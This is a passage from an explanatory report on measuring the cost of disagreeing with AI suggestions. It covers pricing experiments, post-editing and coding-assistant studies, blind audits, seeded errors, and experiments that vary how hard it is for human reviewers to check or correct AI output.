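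The sums of money were tiny. In the medium mazes 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 18.61 credits come to 1.9 cents. The 16.96-credit difference between the medium and easy mazes is harder to convert, because in the easy mazes 100 credits were worth only 5 cents. Someone willing to give up 2 cents for an explanation in either maze would give up 20 credits in the medium one and 40 in the easy one, so the exchange rates tended to shrink the difference in credits. In money, the difference is 1.7 cents plus half a cent for every 10 credits that people gave up in the easy mazes. This reasoning assumes that participants thought in cents. If they looked only at the number of credits, converting the amounts to money makes no sense.

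The rule for adjusting the offers raises another problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a binary search, or bisection, in which each choice halves the range that could contain the indifference point. Their printed formula works differently:

- If the participant picks the maze without the explanation, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100.
- If the participant picks the maze with the explanation, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and the previous one, with 0 standing in for the offer before the first.

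A participant who always picks the explanation first gets an offer of 50 credits, then one of 25. Because the participant accepted 25, the third offer should be lower, but the procedure sets it halfway between the first two, which raises it to 37.5. The next offers are 31.25 and 34.4, and the procedure ends at 32.8. It therefore records a price of 67.2 credits even for someone who would give up all 100. Bisection would have recorded 98.4.

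The formula also fails when a participant refuses an offer after accepting a higher one. Someone who would take the explanation for 40 credits or more accepts 50 and refuses 25. The next offer is 62.5, which is uninformative because they have already accepted 50. They end at 48.4, whereas bisection would have taken them to 39.1. Working through the five choices for four imaginary participants gives:

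| Fewest credits they would accept with the explanation | True price | Price from the printed formula | Price from bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| 70 | 30 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 7.8 | 10.9 |

The printed formula gives too low a price in all four cases, and the error is largest for the participant who values the explanation most. The differences of 17 and 19 credits are probably underestimates if the software followed the formula, but they aren't affected if the formula is a misprint.

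### Bids for an AI's help

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used bids to measure how errors affect people's willingness to use an AI tool. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written prompts, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool with a prompt of their own, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

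The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones.

The bids fell much less than the error rates would justify. A tool that makes one error in ten attempts earns an average of 45 cents per attempt, and one that makes five earns 25 cents. Someone who took the error rates at face value and cared only about winnings would have bid 20 cents less after seeing five errors than after seeing one, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants may have thought that ten examples were too few to judge by, doubted their own prompts, or misunderstood the bidding. The averages don't show which of these explanations apply.

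*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) could compare bids for advice with what the advice was worth. In the first experiment, 311 students in Osaka forecast stock prices from charts, bid for advice, and then forecast the same prices again. A forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. Students could bid up to 10 points for advice from one source: a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of professional analysts, or the average forecast of other students.

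| Source of advice | Average bid | Highest bid at which buyers broke even on average | Average change in earnings when students bought advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 1.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.11 | −1.43 |

Students bid most for the algorithm's advice, the least accurate of the three, though the difference from their bids for the analysts' advice was only marginally significant. Hanaki and colleagues suspected that students bid partly out of curiosity and spent freely because the experimenters had given them the points. To address both, they ran a second experiment with 201 participants, who first earned their points by positioning sliders on a screen and saw the advice after each of 20 rounds whether or not they had bought it. First bids from participants who read the same descriptions as before were lower, at 3.03 for the algorithm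 and 3.75 for the analysts. Bids declined over the rounds, but participants kept overpaying, particularly for the algorithm. They bid more for its advice after it had improved their forecasts, but gave too little weight to whether the improvement had earned back the price.

The bids were also a poor guide to how closely people followed the advice. In the first experiment, students who bid more didn't move their forecasts any further towards the advice. In the second, people who bid more relied more heavily on the advice when it came from the algorithm, but not when it came from the analysts. A manager who learned that staff would pay a lot for an AI tool still wouldn't know how readily they overrule it.

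Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky of Clemson University have a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), that would help to separate beliefs from effort. They plan to have 400 people count objects in pictures under time limits, in one round of 30 tasks with AI recommendations and one without. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one loses 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the participant's group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time. Participants estimate the AI's accuracy and their own accuracy with and without it, then bid for access to it in a third round. The registration, last updated in September 2026, lists no results.

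The researchers plan to calculate how much each participant expects the AI to add to their winnings. If a participant bids more than that, the excess could reflect the effort the AI saves. But the range of prices, from $0.05 to $1.05, may be too narrow. For someone who attempts all 30 tasks, an AI that raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points is worth $1.13 even with the smallest penalty. All bids above $1.05 have the same result, so this participant has no reason to bid the exact value.

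### Pricing disagreement itself

The main criticism of using any of these experiments as evidence on the cost of disagreeing is that they put a price on an AI's help or on access to it, rather than on disagreeing with it. A caseworker might gladly pay for an AI that drafts letters, yet find it easy to overrule. Another might think the AI is worthless but approve its drafts because rejecting one clears the whole form.

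The maze study comes closest to measuring the cost of disagreeing, since an explanation can make a suggestion easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues take its results as evidence that people overrely on AI strategically. But the choices only showed which kind of help people preferred, not whether they would accept a wrong exit to save effort. Participants who rejected the AI's exit also had nothing to rewrite and nobody to answer to, so the study couldn't measure correction cost or accountability cost.

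To put a price on disagreement, an experimenter has to keep the AI's answer the same and change only the work needed to reject it. In the benefits office, the experimenter could give caseworkers draft letters with a deliberate error in the rent, tell them the rent is wrong and supply the right figure, so that they have nothing to check and no doubt about whether to disagree. Caseworkers would correct some drafts by a short route, typing over the figure while the software updates the payment and the letter. They would correct others by a long route, in which they also have to recalculate the payment, rewrite a paragraph and type a justification. Both routes would produce the same correct letter.

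After practicing both, each caseworker chooses between $4 for a letter by the long route and a smaller sum for a letter by the short one. The smaller sum starts at $2 and then changes by $1, 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, using true bisection. One caseworker's choices might be:

| Choice | Short route pays | Long route pays | Caseworker picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $4.00 | Short |
| 2 | $1.00 | $4.00 | Long |
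| 3 | $1.50 | $4.00 | Long |
| 4 | $1.75 | $4.00 | Short |
| 5 | $1.63 | $4.00 | Long |

The indifference point is between $1.63 and $1.75, or about $1.69, so the price of the long route's extra steps is $2.31. For someone who earns $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute, that equals 5.8 minutes of pay. If the long route takes 4 minutes longer, the time accounts for $1.60. The other 71 cents might reflect tedium, or reluctance to put a justification on record.

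If the short route takes almost no time, the result can also be used as the correction cost in the threshold formula. With the earlier losses of 100 minutes for passing a wrong draft and 20 for replacing a right one, a correction cost of 5.8 minutes means the caseworker should start correcting drafts once they are about 21 percent likely to be wrong. If the caseworker's records show corrections starting only at 40 percent, something the experiment didn't measure is discouraging corrections, such as misplaced trust in the AI or worry about a supervisor's reaction.

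The experimenter should draw one choice at random and have the caseworker carry it out on several letters, so that the choices have consequences. Changing one step at a time, such as dropping only the justification, would give a separate price for each step. Checking needs its own comparison, because these caseworkers already know where the error is. The experimenter could pay them to establish whether a rent figure is right, with and without a link to the source. Choices seem safer than bids for all of these measurements, because many people misunderstand the bidding rules.

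### How stated prices go wrong

When stakes are tiny, careless answers cost people almost nothing. In Späth's experiment, the most common asking price for the 60-cent object was 80 cents, a mistake that cost participants only about 2 cents on average. One sign of careless answers is that they bunch at round numbers. Another is inconsistency, such as taking the short route at $1.50 but refusing it at $1.75. Bisection never offers the same choice twice, so the experimenter has to repeat some choices to find inconsistencies. Including an item of known value, like the $2 card, shows how many people understood a bidding procedure.

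Some people enjoy the harder task. Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, asked 116 participants which of two n-back levels they would prefer at equal pay before varying the amounts. Forty of them most valued a level harder than the 1-back. The original procedure can't detect this preference because it never offers less for the harder level than for the easier one, so it records a price close to zero. Asked about their motives, only about a third of participants said they had mainly wanted to avoid effort, while 22 percent had wanted a challenge. A few participants in the maze studies also said they enjoyed the mazes. A cluster of prices near zero is a warning sign that some people may enjoy the task, and asking first which task they would prefer at equal pay shows whether they do. Some caseworkers may like rewriting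 letters, in which case their correction cost is lower than the time they spend suggests.

People who misjudge an AI's accuracy state prices that don't match what its help is worth, as when the Osaka students paid most for the worst advice. An experimenter can ask people how accurate they think the AI is, or tell some of them its true accuracy and see whether their price changes. The two-route design avoids this problem because caseworkers know the draft is wrong whichever route they take.

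The price people state can also reflect both the effort an explanation saves and the accuracy it adds. In the maze study, participants earned credits only for correct answers. Suppose an explanation saved no effort but raised someone's chance of finding the right exit from 70 to 90 percent. They would average about 70 credits per maze either without the explanation, at 100 credits per correct answer, or with it, at 78. This person would give up 22 credits for accuracy alone, which is more than either of the differences that Vasconcelos and colleagues found. If the price rises when the experimenter raises the reward for a correct answer, it probably partly reflects accuracy.

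Westbrook and colleagues avoided most of this problem by paying for effort rather than correct answers. That can tempt people to rush, so they told participants that they would watch for slacking. In the two-route design, the experimenter can refuse to pay until the letter is right. This doesn't favor either route much, because every caseworker has the correct rent from the start.

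## Reading the cost from time, edits and override records

Paying caseworkers to choose between two routes requires an experiment and their cooperation. Ordinary review software can record much of their normal work, including when they open a draft, which documents they look at, what they type and whether they approve the draft. These records are cheap to collect and cover every case, but each type captures only part of the cost of disagreeing.

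| Record | Part of the cost it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review time on drafts approved unchanged | Checking cost | Whether a short review was an easy check or no check |
| Time from the first edit to approval | Correction cost | Checking that continues during the edit |
| Keystrokes and edit distance (how much the text changed) | The typing part of correction cost | The thought behind each change |
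| Accept, edit and reject rates | None directly, only the decisions that the cost influences | How often the AI was wrong |
| Appeals | None directly, only some of the escaped errors | Errors that nobody contests |

Accountability cost is the hardest to see in these records. Logs can show the part that comes from typing a justification, but not worry about a supervisor's reaction. A caseworker who changes the rent in the AI's draft, changes it back and approves it may have been afraid to disagree, or may have reread the tenancy agreement and found that the AI was right.

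### What translation research measures

Translators often correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. This is called post-editing, and researchers have studied it for longer than most kinds of AI review. They usually divide the effort into three kinds, following the translation scholar Hans Krings. Temporal effort is the time the correction takes. Technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thought needed to notice a problem and decide how to fix it. *Time Is Effort* (2025) explains that researchers measure technical effort by logging keystrokes or by comparing the text before and after editing.

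The most widely used comparison, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. It counts the fewest edits that would turn the machine's version into the translator's corrected version:

HTER = fewest edits needed ÷ number of words in the corrected version

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a group of words. Two corrections to a benefits letter show what the count leaves out:

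| Draft | Corrected version | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| We is write about you claim for rent. | We are writing about your claim for rent. | 3 ÷ 8 = 38% |
| The rent includes heating. | The rent excludes heating. | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

A fluent reader can fix a grammar mistake in seconds without opening another document. To check a grammatical sentence saying that the rent includes heating, the caseworker has to find the right clause in the tenancy agreement. If the sentence turns out to be correct, the caseworker has done the same checking but makes no edits, so HTER is zero. HTER therefore roughly measures the typing in a correction and captures almost none of the work of checking.

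*Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about cognitive effort and recommended editing time instead. Editing time includes time spent thinking, but long texts take longer to edit whatever their quality. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of professional translators working in several languages, therefore reports seconds per word of the source text alongside HTER. A benefits office could divide review time by the number of figures in the draft.

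Researchers have also tried to isolate thought by looking at pauses between keystrokes, since long pauses tend to occur at passages that demand more of it. But different pause measures can give different results. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators paused less often when they corrected machine output than when they translated from scratch, which suggests that the machine output saved them some thought. But the average length of their pauses, and the length of the pause before they started typing, showed no clear change.

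Translators normally have the source text beside the draft, and their clients expect them to make changes. Checking the draft and answering for changes are probably easier for them than for a caseworker, so the methods used to study translators apply to other kinds of review better than the resulting numbers do.

### Accepting first and checking later

GitHub Copilot proposes code while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion with a keystroke, and rejects it by pressing escape or typing something else. The software logs these actions, but not what the programmer was doing between them. To find out, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues asked 21 programmers to spend up to about 20 minutes on a coding task (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022). Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their screen and labeled each stretch with one of 12 activities.

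Checking suggestions took 22.4 percent of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14 percent. Activities that existed only because of Copilot took 51.5 percent in total, including checking, waiting, writing prompts and editing suggestions. This was nearly double the estimate from standard measures such as how long a suggestion stays on screen before the programmer accepts it.

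Standard measures miss so much partly because accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean agreeing with it. Programmers sometimes accepted code to read it with color highlighting or to see what Copilot would suggest next, and planned to check it later. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18 percent of those they checked first. A log that records only clicks would count all of these as acceptances. Comparing each suggestion with the code at the end of the task would show which ones the programmer had changed.

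Rejections can also be a misleading measure of disagreement. Programmers who were busy writing often typed straight past a suggestion, and the software logged a rejection even though they may not have read it. The programmers accepted 34 percent of suggestions overall, but not all of the other 66 percent were disagreements, and some of the disagreements took no effort.

The percentages describe Copilot in August 2022, when it mostly offered short pieces of code. Of the 21 programmers, 11 had never used it before. The labels also depend on people's memory of what they were thinking. Even so, the study shows how to divide a log of clicks into checking and correction by recording the screen and having people label the recording while they still remember the work.

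### Timing whole tasks

Labeling recordings is slow, so many studies time the whole task with and without AI. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In this study, 16 developers worked on 246 real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Issues took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster. The 19 percent figure comes from the developers' own reports of how long each issue took, so they seem to have recorded their time more accurately than they judged the overall effect.

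Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's proposals. Three-quarters reported reading every line of AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. In the 44 issues where AI was allowed and the labeled recordings were usable, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. That figure doesn't capture all the time that disagreeing took, because the researchers labeled testing, prompting and waiting separately. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand.

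The 19 percent slowdown is even further from measuring that cost. It combines all the time AI added to the work with all the time it saved, so the same slowdown could come from slow checking or from quick checking of very poor code.

Lijo reanalyzed METR's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages. The 19 percent figure is a geometric mean, which averages the proportional change. Comparing total hours, which a manager planning staff hours needs to do, gives 24 percent. For example, suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand, and with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The geometric mean is unchanged because one task took half as long and the other twice as long, but the total rises from 120 minutes to 150, or 25 percent. In METR's data, times varied more with AI than without it, which accounts for most of the gap between 19 and 24 percent.

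Both figures adjust for the issues assigned to AI being slightly longer, according to the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, total hours were 34 percent higher. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 16 developers. METR's 95 percent interval for the slowdown runs from about 2 to 39 percent, while a method that Lijo considers more reliable for so few people gives an interval that just includes zero. Developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it, so the two times can't be compared for the same issue, and the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of issues.

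METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Task times had also become less reliable, because people ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran.

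METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave everyone the same programming problem so that developers couldn't choose their tasks, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI, so this doesn't show how much faster either was than people working without it. The 2025 slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR believes that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but its later trials don't establish by how much.

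Surveys don't supply the missing measurements. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR doubts the size of such estimates, partly because developers in its first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. Surveys can show who says they check answers. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 91.5 percent of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers reported verifying them, compared with 80.8 percent of other users, but it didn't measure how long verifying took.

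Transcripts of work with AI agents are another possible source. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used the messages that seven of its staff typed to a coding agent to estimate how long they had spent working with it. Silent reading is hard to detect in transcripts, which seriously limits their use for measuring the effort of checking an agent's work.

### When someone else does the checking

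Timing the person who uses the AI misses any checking done by a colleague. At software companies, a second developer usually reviews a change before it goes into the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million records of work at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. AI agents made coding more productive, but part of the time saved in writing code went into review. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

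*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than individual productivity. The rise in incidents suggests that the extra review time wasn't enough to catch the extra errors, but the data don't come from an experiment, so other changes at these companies may have contributed.

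Longer review times need careful interpretation because the time from submission to approval includes any days when the change sat in a queue and nobody looked at it. To measure how long checking takes, an office should log only the time a reviewer has the draft and its sources open.

### The break-even cost of an error

Judged by time records alone, a caseworker who approves every draft unread is the most productive person in the office. Lijo's solution is to report time together with errors. For two groups, one working with AI and one by hand, this takes two figures:

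- Time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time by hand)
- Excess escaped errors = share of finished work with an error when people use AI − share with an error when they work by hand

Both figures describe the finished work, so the time with AI includes checking and correction. The error counts come from a *blind audit*, in which auditors examine both groups' work without knowing which group produced it. The comparison matters because people also make mistakes when they work without AI.

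If the AI saves time but lets through more errors, whether it is worthwhile depends on what an error costs later. The break-even cost is the point at which the later damage cancels the time saved:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose a benefits letter takes 60 minutes by hand and 42 with AI, and the share of letters that go out wrong rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. The AI saves 18 minutes a letter but adds three errors per hundred letters, so the office breaks even if each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. Over a hundred letters, the AI saves 1,800 minutes before corrections, which leaves the office 600 minutes ahead if each extra error takes 400 minutes to fix and 900 minutes behind if each takes 900. Harm to applicants, such as a missed rent payment, should also be counted, even though it doesn't appear in the office's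 time records.

Lijo applies this to the experiment with management consultants mentioned earlier. On the task chosen to be difficult for the AI, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent were right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 extra errors per consultant gives a break-even time of 47 minutes. The AI was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer took less than that, which is not much longer than the task took without AI.

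The same calculation can measure the loss from misplaced trust. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of the true figure, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, as its instructions counted time, and let through 22.5 more errors per hundred drafts. The time saved would outweigh those errors only if each one lost less than about 95 minutes, but the instructions counted each escaped error as a loss of 600.

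METR's first trial didn't include a blind audit. The nearest substitute is the time developers spent fixing their work after a colleague reviewed it, which averaged 14.9 minutes per issue with AI allowed and 9.7 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and this measure covers only the problems the colleague noticed.

Review time also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to grade an AI's version. Lijo uses the grading time as the review time. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes. If someone reviews every version, AI can make the work at most about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ (109 + 4.5)), even if no version needs correcting. Making the AI's work easier to check would raise this limit, but making it more accurate wouldn't.

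### Three explanations for a low override rate

A low override rate can mean that the AI is accurate, that disagreeing costs too much or that reviewers aren't paying attention. Imagine three offices that each receive 1,000 drafts and override 40 of them:

| | Accurate AI | Costly correction | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts from the AI | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers correct | 36 | 36 | 36 |
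| Right drafts that reviewers change | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Escaped errors | 4 | 164 | 164 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| Typical review time, right drafts | 3 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| Typical review time, wrong drafts approved | Too few to measure | 7 min | 1 min |

A blind audit identifies the office with the accurate AI. The auditor works out the right payment for a random sample of approved drafts, without seeing the AI's figure or knowing what the caseworker did. In a sample of 50, the auditor should expect eight or nine errors in either office with 164 escaped errors, and probably none in the office with four. Auditing some overrides as well would show how many were mistakes.

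Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit because overpaid applicants have no reason to appeal and some underpaid applicants can't spare the effort. Even when someone does appeal, the office can tell whether the AI misread the rent or the caseworker mistyped it only if it has kept the AI's original draft.

An audit can't show whether caseworkers approve errors because correcting them takes too much effort or because they aren't paying attention, since the same errors get through either way. Comparing review times for correct and incorrect drafts can help. Caseworkers who notice an error but don't think it is worth correcting will tend to spend longer on that draft before approving it, while those who aren't reading will spend about the same time on both kinds. But the comparison can mislead if the AI makes most of its errors in complicated cases, since these take longer to read anyway.

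The office can solve this problem by seeding errors. It takes drafts that it knows are right, changes the rent in a randomly chosen half, and holds the letters back until someone has corrected them. Because the errors were assigned at random, a difference in average review time too large to be chance must be a reaction to them. The office also learns how often reviewers catch this kind of error, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It can then let reviewers flag doubtful drafts with one click, without having to correct them. If they flag many seeded errors that they would normally approve, the work or exposure involved in correcting drafts probably deters them from doing it.

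Reviewers who are put off by the effort of checking are harder to distinguish from inattentive ones. A caseworker who would check the rent if the tenancy agreement were one click away, but won't spend ten minutes looking for it, leaves the same record of short reviews and few corrections as one who isn't concentrating. Checking also has no natural end point. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who points out that people checking AI output don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Review time therefore shows how long someone chose to look, which may be much less than the time needed to find the error. To learn whether the effort of checking is the obstacle, the office has to make checking easier in some randomly chosen cases and see whether reviewers catch more errors.

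## Experiments that change the effort of checking or correcting

To test whether effort leads reviewers to accept wrong answers, a researcher can show them all the same AI answers, make checking or correcting easier for a randomly chosen half, and count how many wrong answers each half accepts. The result is easiest to interpret if the change makes only one of the two easier, such as a link to the source for checking or a form that automatically recalculates a payment for correcting.

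### Mazes that are easier or harder to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers in the four maze studies before their pricing study. Each maze had four possible exits, and the simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practiced with feedback and then worked without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

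Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by following the path, without solving the maze themselves.

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half worked on small (10 × 10 squares) and medium (25 × 25) mazes, and the other half on large ones (50 × 50). Study 2 added 170 people who saw the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which are much harder to follow. Study 4 had 114 participants, who earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

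| Study | Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted path added | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Highlighted path added | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Highlighted path added | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
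| 4 | Highlighted path added | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| 4 | 50 cents per correct answer instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The reductions are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably in log-odds, in which case a reduction of 1.74 would take someone from accepting half of the AI's wrong suggestions to accepting about 15 percent of them.

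The highlighted path clearly helped only in the large mazes. A small maze is easy to solve unaided, so the path saves little effort. Written directions were no better than no explanation, even in large mazes. The benefit of an explanation seems to depend on how much work it saves. The evidence from Study 2 is slightly weaker than the rest, because it compares new recruits with people who had taken part in Study 1.

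Study 3 made the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who worked on large mazes with this aid accepted a wrong exit, but the group was so small that the result is compatible with as many as 18 percent of people accepting at least one. An office could try something similar with software that highlights any figure in a draft that doesn't match the scanned document, though the software would also make mistakes.

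Participants also accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones when they had no explanation. This may be because some people tried to solve the harder mazes, failed and fell back on the AI. But in Study 4, the same people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more, so they were able to catch some of the errors they let through at 1 cent.

The main limitation is that the AI was simulated and its explanations were unusually good. They always showed a path that people could verify, whereas many real explanations only show which parts of an image or text influenced the answer. That may not help a reviewer tell whether the answer is right.

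In later work on other tasks, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), showing the complete solution worked better still. This fits the maze results, since a complete solution leaves the reviewer less to work out.

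### Having to type in the right answer

Beck and colleagues changed the correction cost in their experiment on emissions figures. They wrote the supposed AI's figures by hand so that they could control the errors. The 2,784 participants each saw ten tables, of which the last seven counted. Chance decided which participants had to type in the right value after marking a figure as wrong. It also decided two other things, which made eight groups in all:

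- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI affect later reviews.
- Participants either could win a bonus for accuracy or had no such offer.

The participants who had to type, and who made fewer corrections, accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent (p = 0.028). When Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took, the difference in corrections remained but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

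Beck and colleagues show the separate effects on wrong and right figures only in charts, but the accuracy scores indicate the net effect. A difference of two percentage points over seven tables is 0.14 of a table per participant. For every 100 participants, the mistaken rejections that the typing requirement prevented therefore outnumbered the extra errors it let through by about 14.

The threshold formula predicts both changes, because when correcting takes more effort, reviewers stop acting on their weakest suspicions, some of which are right and some wrong. Whether this is good for an office depends on how much damage a missed error does compared with a mistaken correction that spoils a good draft.

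To type in the right value, a participant also has to find it. Someone who suspects that a figure comes from the wrong year has to look up the figure for the right year, and may discover that the AI was correct after all. The requirement may therefore have made some people check more carefully and discouraged others from objecting. To measure the effort of correcting separately, an experimenter could show the right value after a participant flags a figure and ask them to copy it.

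The accuracy of the first three figures did not meaningfully affect how people judged the rest. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered the earlier survey, the more skeptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favorable attitudes.

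The test may have exaggerated the benefit of skepticism because four of the seven figures were wrong. If a skeptic rejected an extra 10 percent of both the wrong and the right figures, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points in this experiment, but fall by 8 points with an AI that is wrong only 10 percent of the time. An office that picked its most skeptical staff as reviewers would catch more errors, but might also rework many more good drafts.

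### Why bonuses worked in only one experiment

Paying people for accuracy reduced overreliance in the maze study but not in the emissions study.

| | Vasconcelos and colleagues, Study 4 | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 2,784 |
| Payment for accuracy | 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct answer | 75 pence for the most accurate 10 percent, or nothing |
| Comparison | Each person worked at both rates | Different people had the bonus or no bonus |
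| What it takes to find an error | Patience | Patience, and sometimes knowledge of accounting rules |
| Result | Higher pay reduced overreliance | No meaningful effect |

The emissions study had by far the larger sample, so a small sample doesn't explain its null result. But the payments were very different. At the higher rate, someone could earn $4 from eight mazes, as much as the basic fee for the whole session. The emissions bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person, on top of a fee of £1.95, and only the top tenth received a bonus. Participants who doubted they could reach the top tenth had no financial reason to check another figure.

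Working at both rates probably also made the difference in pay more noticeable. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains and losses against a reference point. But with this design, the 1-cent rate may have discouraged people as much as the 50-cent rate motivated them, and Study 4 can't separate the two effects because it had no group without a bonus.

Ability may have mattered too. Participants in the emissions study caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, which a bonus can't supply. Still, they missed about 23 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, so more effort could have helped. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best.

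The size and certainty of the payment seem the most likely explanation, because the experiments differ so much in both. Offering emissions reviewers a fixed sum for each correct judgment would test this. Without that test, the null result shows that a small prize for the top performers doesn't work, but not that reviewers ignore incentives.

### Making people think before they agree

Designers can also make agreeing take more effort. *Cognitive forcing* requires people to do something that interrupts quick acceptance, such as waiting for the AI's answer or giving their own answer first. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. If caseworkers have to read the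 tenancy agreement and enter the rent before they see the draft, approving the draft no longer saves them that work.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test with 199 participants. Looking at pictures of meals, participants chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute that would reduce carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some used a forcing design and some had no AI. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

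| | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best substitute | 3% | 9% | 18% |

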